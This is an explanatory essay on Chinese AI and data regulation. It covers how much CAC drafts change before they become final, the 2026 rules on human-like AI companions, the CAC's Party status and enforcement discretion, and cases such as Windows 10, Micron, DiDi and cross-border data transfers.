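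Zhejiang University released a 99-article expert draft of an AI law on September 24, 2026, according to Red Star News's *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布 对话孙笑侠* (2026), and replaced it with version 2.0 on November 7. Yang (2026), in *浙大发布《人工智能法》建议稿2.0版*, reported that the new version deals with AI agents that act for their users, including the problem of who should bear the cost when an agent orders the wrong takeaway meal. Webster's 2023 caution applies to both versions.

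### How much CAC drafts usually change

One dramatic revision doesn't show that drafts are generally unreliable. To find out what usually happens, Brussee collected 49 final documents that the CAC had issued or drafted between 2014 and 2023, along with 33 drafts. Eight of the drafts had no final version yet, which left 25 pairs to compare.

He used two standard measures of similarity, both running from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Cosine similarity treats each text as a list of word counts and measures the angle between the two lists, so it picks up changes in the mix of words but largely ignores changes in length. Jaccard similarity counts distinct words:

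Jaccard similarity = distinct words found in both texts ÷ distinct words found in either text

If a draft and a final text each contain 500 distinct words and share 400 of them, the score is 400 ÷ 600, or about 0.67.

Brussee tested four hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| Drafts change more where the CAC has weaker policy preferences | Supported: median Jaccard score of 0.53 where preferences were weak, 0.78 where they were strong |
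| Drafts change more on socially contentious topics | No clear support |
| The involvement of other agencies has only a limited effect | Partly supported: texts with more issuers changed more, and the link was stronger than earlier research implied |
| Drafts change more in new fields | No clear support |

If a draft and its final version have equally large vocabularies, a score of 0.53 means they share about 69 percent of their distinct words, and a score of 0.78 means they share about 88 percent. Drafts on censorship and critical infrastructure changed least, and those on personal information, data exports and AI changed more. Public controversy seemed to matter on some topics, such as personal information, where people complained mostly about companies and not the state.

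The Generative AI Measures were the second most heavily amended document in the collection and had the second-highest number of issuing agencies. Across the collection, however, the correlation between the number of issuers and the similarity of draft and final texts was only −0.25 on the Jaccard measure and −0.38 on the cosine measure, so the number of issuers accounts for roughly 6 to 14 percent of the variation. The correlation is much stronger without one outlier, a set of national security rules with 13 co-issuers that hardly changed. Readers also could not have counted the agencies behind the generative AI draft in April 2023, because the CAC released it alone and the other six agencies appeared only on the final version.

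The measures are weak for legal texts because the amount of rewording may not match the change in legal effect. Replacing "ensure" with "take effective measures to improve" changes only a few words but can alter most of a company's liability. Reorganising a chapter can lower the score even if everyone's duties stay the same. Brussee also had to judge how strongly the CAC felt about each topic and how contentious it was. He acknowledges that 25 pairs cannot establish causes, and that officials may have changed a draft because of private negotiations rather than public comments.

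The study still helps readers judge which drafts are likely to change. A draft on censorship will probably survive with modest edits, while one that could hold back an industry the leadership wants to promote is more likely to change. The clauses that cost companies most are the obvious place to look for changes.

### The rules on human-like AI

Specialists had a chance to make that kind of prediction when, on December 27, 2025, the CAC proposed rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and interact emotionally with users, such as virtual companions. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026) gives the comment deadline as January 25. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, the draft would have required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours,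 hand a conversation to a human if a user spoke of suicide, and get separate consent before training models on users' conversations.

While the CAC was still revising the draft, Singer and Sheehan (2026) called the consent rule "a prime candidate for being softened or removed entirely" in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*. Existing standards let companies use the data covered by the rule unless users opted out, and almost all companies did so. Singer and Sheehan also noted that the draft's definition could cover nearly every public chatbot. They thought the CAC was unlikely to impose such strict rules so widely, because regulators had spent three years making compliance easier to avoid damaging China's competitiveness in AI.

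The CAC and four other agencies published the final rules on April 10, 2026, 75 days after comments closed, and they took effect on July 15, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. As in 2023, the other agencies' names appeared only on the final version. The final rules leave out customer-service bots and productivity tools, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *China Sets July 15 Deadline for Companion AI Compliance*. That article is somewhat careless, since it omits the CAC from the list of issuers. If it is right about the scope, Singer and Sheehan were right about that too, but not necessarily about consent.

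Officials also appear to have added a user identification requirement to the final rules. Article 12 makes providers sign service agreements with users, and Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for Administration of Anthropomorphic Artificial Intelligence Interaction Services* classes it as a requirement of this kind. The December draft asked for guardians' and emergency contacts' details for children and elderly people, but it had no general identification clause. In 2023, by contrast, officials cut the real-name clause that had been in the draft, so a reader who had learned from that case to expect only softer final texts would have missed this addition.

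## The issuing body and enforcement

Once a rule is final, its effect depends on who enforces it and how strictly. The CAC usually enforces Chinese rules on AI and data, and its legal position is unusual.

### One structure, two nameplates

Webster told the US commission in 2018 that the CAC was formally a "one structure, two nameplates" body, whose government name is the State Internet Information Office. The CAC serves a Party commission chaired by Xi, the Central Commission for Cybersecurity and Informatization. "Informatization" is the official word for spreading digital technology through the economy and government. Xi created the commission's predecessor in 2014 to centralise decisions that had been spread across the public security, industry and propaganda authorities, as well as the military and intelligence services.

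The CAC grew out of the propaganda system. Cory (2026), in testimony to the same US commission, traces it to an office set up in 2011 to manage online content. It took charge of all such content in August 2014, but the Lowy Institute says it struggled at first to control better-resourced agencies such as the police ministry. Lee (2022) notes in *Cyberspace Governance in China* that, as of 2022, every CAC director had also been a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department.

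The science ministry, not the CAC, was the key agency for AI from 2017 to early 2020, a period of heavy investment and minimal regulation, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The CAC then gained powers under the three laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. By 2026 it oversaw chatbots, data exports and cybersecurity reviews. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, allow fines of up to 10 million yuan for severe violations.

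The CAC still shares responsibility for cybersecurity and data policy with other agencies. The police ministry leads hands-on cybersecurity work, and the National Data Bureau, established in October 2023, promotes the use and trading of data. When the bureau was founded, Tom Nunlist of Trivium China expected the CAC to remain responsible for security while the bureau dealt mainly with development. Cory thinks this understates the friction. He cites a CAC draft from January 2026 on classifying financial data, which in effect supersedes the central bank's own five-level system. The draft is good evidence that the CAC's authority is expanding, though into the central bank's area rather than the data bureau's.

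The CAC's Party status also affects what companies can do when they disagree with it. A 2022 DigiChina analysis of its draft enforcement procedures concluded that the CAC did not appear to be technically bound by China's law on administrative punishments, except where it chose to adopt that law's requirements. The draft left out a rule that the person chairing a hearing must not have investigated the case. The analysis found no lawsuits against the central CAC, and the agency had not published its full decisions in enforcement cases. Readers can therefore learn much less from the CAC's rules about how it decides that a company has broken them than about what they require.

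### What the issuer adds to a text

The CAC can punish chatbot companies that break its rules. The foreign ministry doesn't regulate these companies. Its 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan is therefore better evidence of what Chinese diplomats will propose abroad than of what developers must do at home, even though, as Webster told Hendrix, the premier had effectively announced the plan himself.

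Technical Committee 260, the standards body behind the nonbinding Personal Information Security Specification, is easy to underrate. According to Lee, a deputy director of the CAC heads the committee, and senior people from the police and industry ministries sit on it. The people whose advice a company ignores may later inspect its systems.

Cory describes some of the committee's standards as "quasi-binding". One example is its March 2024 standard for classifying data, which ministries must follow when deciding what counts as "important data" in their own industries. The committee also wrote an AI safety framework in September 2024 that the CAC later endorsed as policy guidance. A voluntary standard can therefore affect a company more in practice than an initiative launched by the premier.

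### The Windows 10 dispute

Knowing which body issued a document matters partly because different parts of the government want different things. Webster argued in 2018 that there was a "perennial tension" between offices responsible for security and those responsible for economic and technological development. Large Chinese technology companies also had influence, and rarely agreed entirely with their regulators. ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs* gives an example from outside AI, in which Alibaba and Tencent refused to hand over customers' loan data to a national credit-scoring scheme.

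Webster also thought that informal arrangements with officials could help a company get around a troublesome rule but made the system as a whole less predictable.

The 2017 argument over the government edition of Windows 10 involved both points. Microsoft and its partner, the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, had a product that had already been through user and security testing. Ni Guangnan, the engineer who wanted government purchases stopped, rejected those tests because they predated the Cybersecurity Law. Webster thought the source-code review that Ni demanded could lose Microsoft some of its intellectual property. Wang Jun, of the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, replied that, as he understood it, Microsoft was willing to open its code if its intellectual property was protected. He called the project "a positive and meaningful attempt".

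Ni and Wang can each be linked to both security and development. *Microsoft in China* cites a 2017 analysis by the security company Recorded Future that ties the centre that employed Wang to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Recorded Future thought the centre's reviews might let the ministry find and exploit weaknesses in foreign products. If so, a security agency had its own reason to prefer a reviewed foreign product to no foreign product. Ni's goal of a Chinese operating system was as much about industry as about security.

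Reporting by Reuters, carried in The Standard's *Microsoft retreats in China but AI boom helps it keep a window open*, shows that much of this happened outside formal law. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, personally negotiated the product's release with finance ministry officials, according to a person familiar with the matter. Several government agencies adopted it, though it did less well than Microsoft had hoped. Around the time of its launch, the government introduced procurement guidelines for "safe and reliable" services, and Microsoft says officials have never regarded any foreign operating system as compliant.

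Non-compliant products were not banned, but Paul Triolo, Webster's frequent co-author, told Reuters that administrators who used them faced more security checks and had to seek extra approvals. Reuters examined six government procurement guides published between December 2023 and May 2026. Five did not recommend Microsoft, and the sixth listed the government edition subject to unexplained "additional management requirements".

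The product was due to be retired in February 2027. In August 2026, The Next Web's *China is removing Microsoft’s Windows 10 from state agencies*, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Ministry of State Security had told some state-linked bodies to uninstall it early over data security concerns. Microsoft said it knew of no security incident. The ministry linked to Wang's centre thus did roughly what Ni had asked for nine years earlier.

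In 2018 Webster asked whether informal approvals negotiated with regulators would "stick". This one did for several years, but officials gradually reduced its value, mainly through purchasing guidance. Anyone watching only the Cybersecurity Law would have missed the decline.

### Sending data abroad

The rules on data transfers took even longer to settle. Article 37 of the Cybersecurity Law requires operators of critical information infrastructure to undergo a security assessment before they send personal information or "important data" abroad. When the law took effect in June 2017, nobody outside the government knew exactly what that assessment would involve. That September, the United States complained at the World Trade Organization that the planned rules would burden foreign companies most, because they routinely send data to headquarters.

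The reply about unresolved "controversy and compromise" that Webster later quoted to the commission came from the police ministry's Third Research Institute, which posted it on WeChat with a Chinese translation of the American complaint. The admission is more telling because an institute under a security ministry had little obvious reason to publicize disagreement.

Samm Sacks, Triolo and Webster discussed the post in DigiChina's *Beyond the Worst-Case Assumptions on China’s Cybersecurity Law* (2017). They wrote that CAC officials had been calling in foreign companies, trade groups and sometimes embassy staff for long sessions to explain the rules and take comments. People in China concerned with Chinese companies' overseas expansion also saw drawbacks in heavy restrictions. The three thought the final rules might be less bleak than many Americans feared, although the uncertainty was already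 costly.

Their optimism had a precedent. In December 2015 the government had dropped a clause from its Counterterrorism Law that would have made telecom and internet providers keep all their data and equipment in China. But Lawfare's *China’s Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* adds that many companies began planning to store data in China anyway, in case stricter rules followed.

The government completed the transfer system in stages, which Cory sets out:

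- **2022:** Companies needed a CAC security assessment to transfer data on more than 100,000 people.
- **March 2024:** The CAC raised that threshold to one million. It also exempted some transfers, including those needed for e-commerce contracts and many involving non-sensitive information on fewer than 100,000 people.
- **January 2026:** Rules on certification took effect, which completed the three legal routes for sending personal information abroad. The others are the security assessment and a standard contract.

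Free-trade zones can also publish "negative lists" of restricted data and let companies export the rest more freely. By June 2025, zones in five places had lists covering 17 industries.

The 2017 forecast was right about the direction. Raising the threshold tenfold gave smaller companies relief. But Webster and two co-authors, whom Cory cites, later noted that it isn't hard for a company to exceed one million users in a country with 1.09 billion people online. The exemptions also exclude "important data", a category that national rules still define loosely, so a regulator could decide after the fact that a company's ordinary commercial records qualify. Cory doubts that the relaxation has made much commercial difference so far. In September 2025 the authorities penalised Dior for sending personal information to its French parent company without approval, the kind of transfer to headquarters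 that the United States had raised eight years earlier.

### Micron and the uses of vagueness

Webster told the commission in 2018, "Where there is ambiguity, there is discretion." A good test of this claim came on March 31, 2023, when the CAC announced a cybersecurity review of Micron, an American maker of memory chips. Such reviews examine whether technology or a company's handling of data threatens national security. The notice cited supply-chain security and the relevant laws but gave almost no detail.

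Webster analysed the Micron notice a week later in DigiChina's *Targeting U.S. Chip Firm Micron, China's Cybersecurity Reviews Continue to Evolve* (2023). The published rules clearly required operators of critical infrastructure to file for review before buying technology that might affect national security, and companies with data on more than a million users to file before listing their shares abroad. The notice fitted neither case well. The CAC may have received several purchase requests and decided to examine the supplier all at once, but Webster thought it at least as likely that the agency had acted on its own initiative under broad national security powers.

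He had a precedent in DiDi, a Chinese ride-hailing company. The CAC began reviewing DiDi in July 2021, two days after the company raised $4.4 billion by listing in New York, according to DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China’s Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022). No published trigger for a review clearly covered the case. Days later the CAC proposed adding foreign listings to the rules, and in 2022 it fined DiDi about $1.2 billion.

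As written, the system seemed to judge each product separately for each use, so hardware that was safe enough for a factory might be too risky for the electricity grid. Webster ended by asking whether the CAC would keep to that approach or could use a review to shut a supplier out of critical infrastructure altogether.

On May 21 the regulator said operators of critical infrastructure should stop buying Micron products, Fortune (2023) reported. RANE's *By Banning U.S. Chipmaker Micron, China Hits Back at Western Tech Restrictions* (2023) called this ban narrower than the blanket one some had feared, since most of Micron's memory chips went into consumer electronics. But RANE expected Chinese technology companies that wanted Beijing's support to phase out the chips anyway.

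The decision supports Webster's point about discretion. According to Cory, the authorities never disclosed the specific facts behind it. JURIST's *China bans US chip maker from critical infrastructure projects* (2023) noted that the Cybersecurity Law did not make clear how reviews worked. Because critical infrastructure was so loosely defined, the ban's scope was also unclear, and a cautious company could avoid trouble by buying its memory from another supplier.

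If anything, Webster's 2018 account was too mild. He said regulators could exploit ambiguity "while definitions are still being clarified", which suggests a temporary problem. Five years later, after the State Council had issued regulations on critical infrastructure, he still found its boundaries "sometimes hard-to-discern". He attributed this to legislators knowing that technology would change quickly. Cory quotes the same passage but concludes, more harshly, that the system is a discretionary tool of state power. The DiDi case supports Cory's view, because the CAC acted first and wrote the trigger that fit the case afterwards.

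### The labelling campaign

Other enforcement is much more public. Each year the CAC announces a campaign called Qinglang, which Webster translated for Hendrix as "Clean and Bright". In 2025 one target was AI-generated content that influencers and other self-publishing accounts had posted without a conspicuous label. Platforms such as Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, were also expected to keep a label attached as a post spread, and to look for metadata or other signs of AI content that a user had not declared.

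A campaign like this shows which of many existing rules officials want enforced now. It doesn't show how many people comply, and Webster gave no figures for punishments. It may even mean that many users had been ignoring the rule. According to a headline in the news digest Agentic Phenomenology's *China AI · 2026-05-02* (2026), the CAC has since penalised CapCut, Maoxiang and Dreamina, three AI or video apps, for labelling violations. If that is right, enforcement now extends to the companies that make the tools.

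Priorities can also change quickly, and Cory warns foreign companies that this may happen without notice. In November 2024, the CAC and three other agencies launched a campaign against abuses of platform algorithms.

One contributor to the June 2026 ChinaFile discussion argued that China's generative AI rules continued its earlier approach to the internet, which mixed political repression, market regulation and attention to genuine social harms. The contributor thought other governments could learn which policy tools work, even if their goals were different. They would need to know what happens after a campaign, which they can't learn from announcements alone.

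### Events abroad

Webster claims that Chinese regulators respond to foreign events. One example is their response to the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. In 2018 Webster said it had a relatively strong influence on China's emerging data rules, and that the drafters had deliberately made parts of those rules compatible with foreign systems. Lee also sees lessons from the European law in the Chinese drafts of the late 2010s. Readers can check for this kind of influence by comparing the texts.

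In 2018 the United States decided to cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, from US components. Webster said the decision reinforced the view in China that the country needed its own components and that the United States might be an unreliable supplier. He also stressed that Chinese leaders already wanted domestic components and less dependence on US suppliers. This makes the decision's effect hard to isolate, and the evidence probably doesn't support a stronger claim than that it reinforced existing views.

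The Micron review fits the same pattern. Hong Yanqing, a law professor whose commentary Webster translated in the DigiChina article, linked the review to repeated changes in US export controls. Chinese media had also accused Micron of lobbying for restrictions on China's chip industry, which Webster reported without endorsing. The rules list supply disruptions caused by "political, diplomatic, and trade factors" among the risks a review should consider, so retaliation and a sincere worry about supply could lead to the same decision.

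Under Webster's principle, foreign pressure can make Chinese officials either more or less accommodating, so almost any decision that follows a foreign event can be made to fit. The principle is a useful reminder to look abroad for causes, but it gives little help predicting which way officials will move.

### How much disagreement is left under Xi?

Xi has spent more than a decade centralising the government, which is an obvious objection to Webster's picture of it as divided. Lee explains that a commission chaired by Xi makes bureaucratic turf wars riskier to start, because it draws the top leadership's attention to them, and provides a forum for settling them authoritatively. Cory goes further and argues that the Party's security interests override the data bureau's development goals whenever the two conflict.

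Yet Lee also calls the system a "noodle bowl" of overlapping bodies, and says it arguably owes as much to inertia, infighting and compromise as to design. A 2025 study that Cory cites found that city-level CAC offices set different priorities even within one province, with some putting surveillance first and others the local digital economy. Central control evidently doesn't produce uniform enforcement, although different local priorities don't amount to open opposition to Beijing.

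Outsiders also have trouble identifying disagreement. Ni and Wang were engineers giving their opinions, and neither spoke for a ministry. The number of agencies that sign a rule is a weak guide, since Brussee found only a modest link between the number of issuers and how much a draft changed. Cory says that no meeting of the commission that could settle disputes has ever been publicly reported, though state media covered the first meeting of its predecessor in 2014.

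The data-transfer rules are the strongest evidence for Webster's view. A government institute publicly admitted that the argument was unresolved, and officials kept revising the rules for years, moving towards what companies wanted. But outsiders can't show that one faction beat another, and the leadership may have changed its mind as the economy slowed. The Micron case offers no comparable evidence. The review office is supposed to consult a dozen departments, but there is no public record of any objecting. It is reasonable to expect more visible bargaining over rules that are costly to Chinese companies, and much less once the leadership treats a foreign supplier as a security threat.
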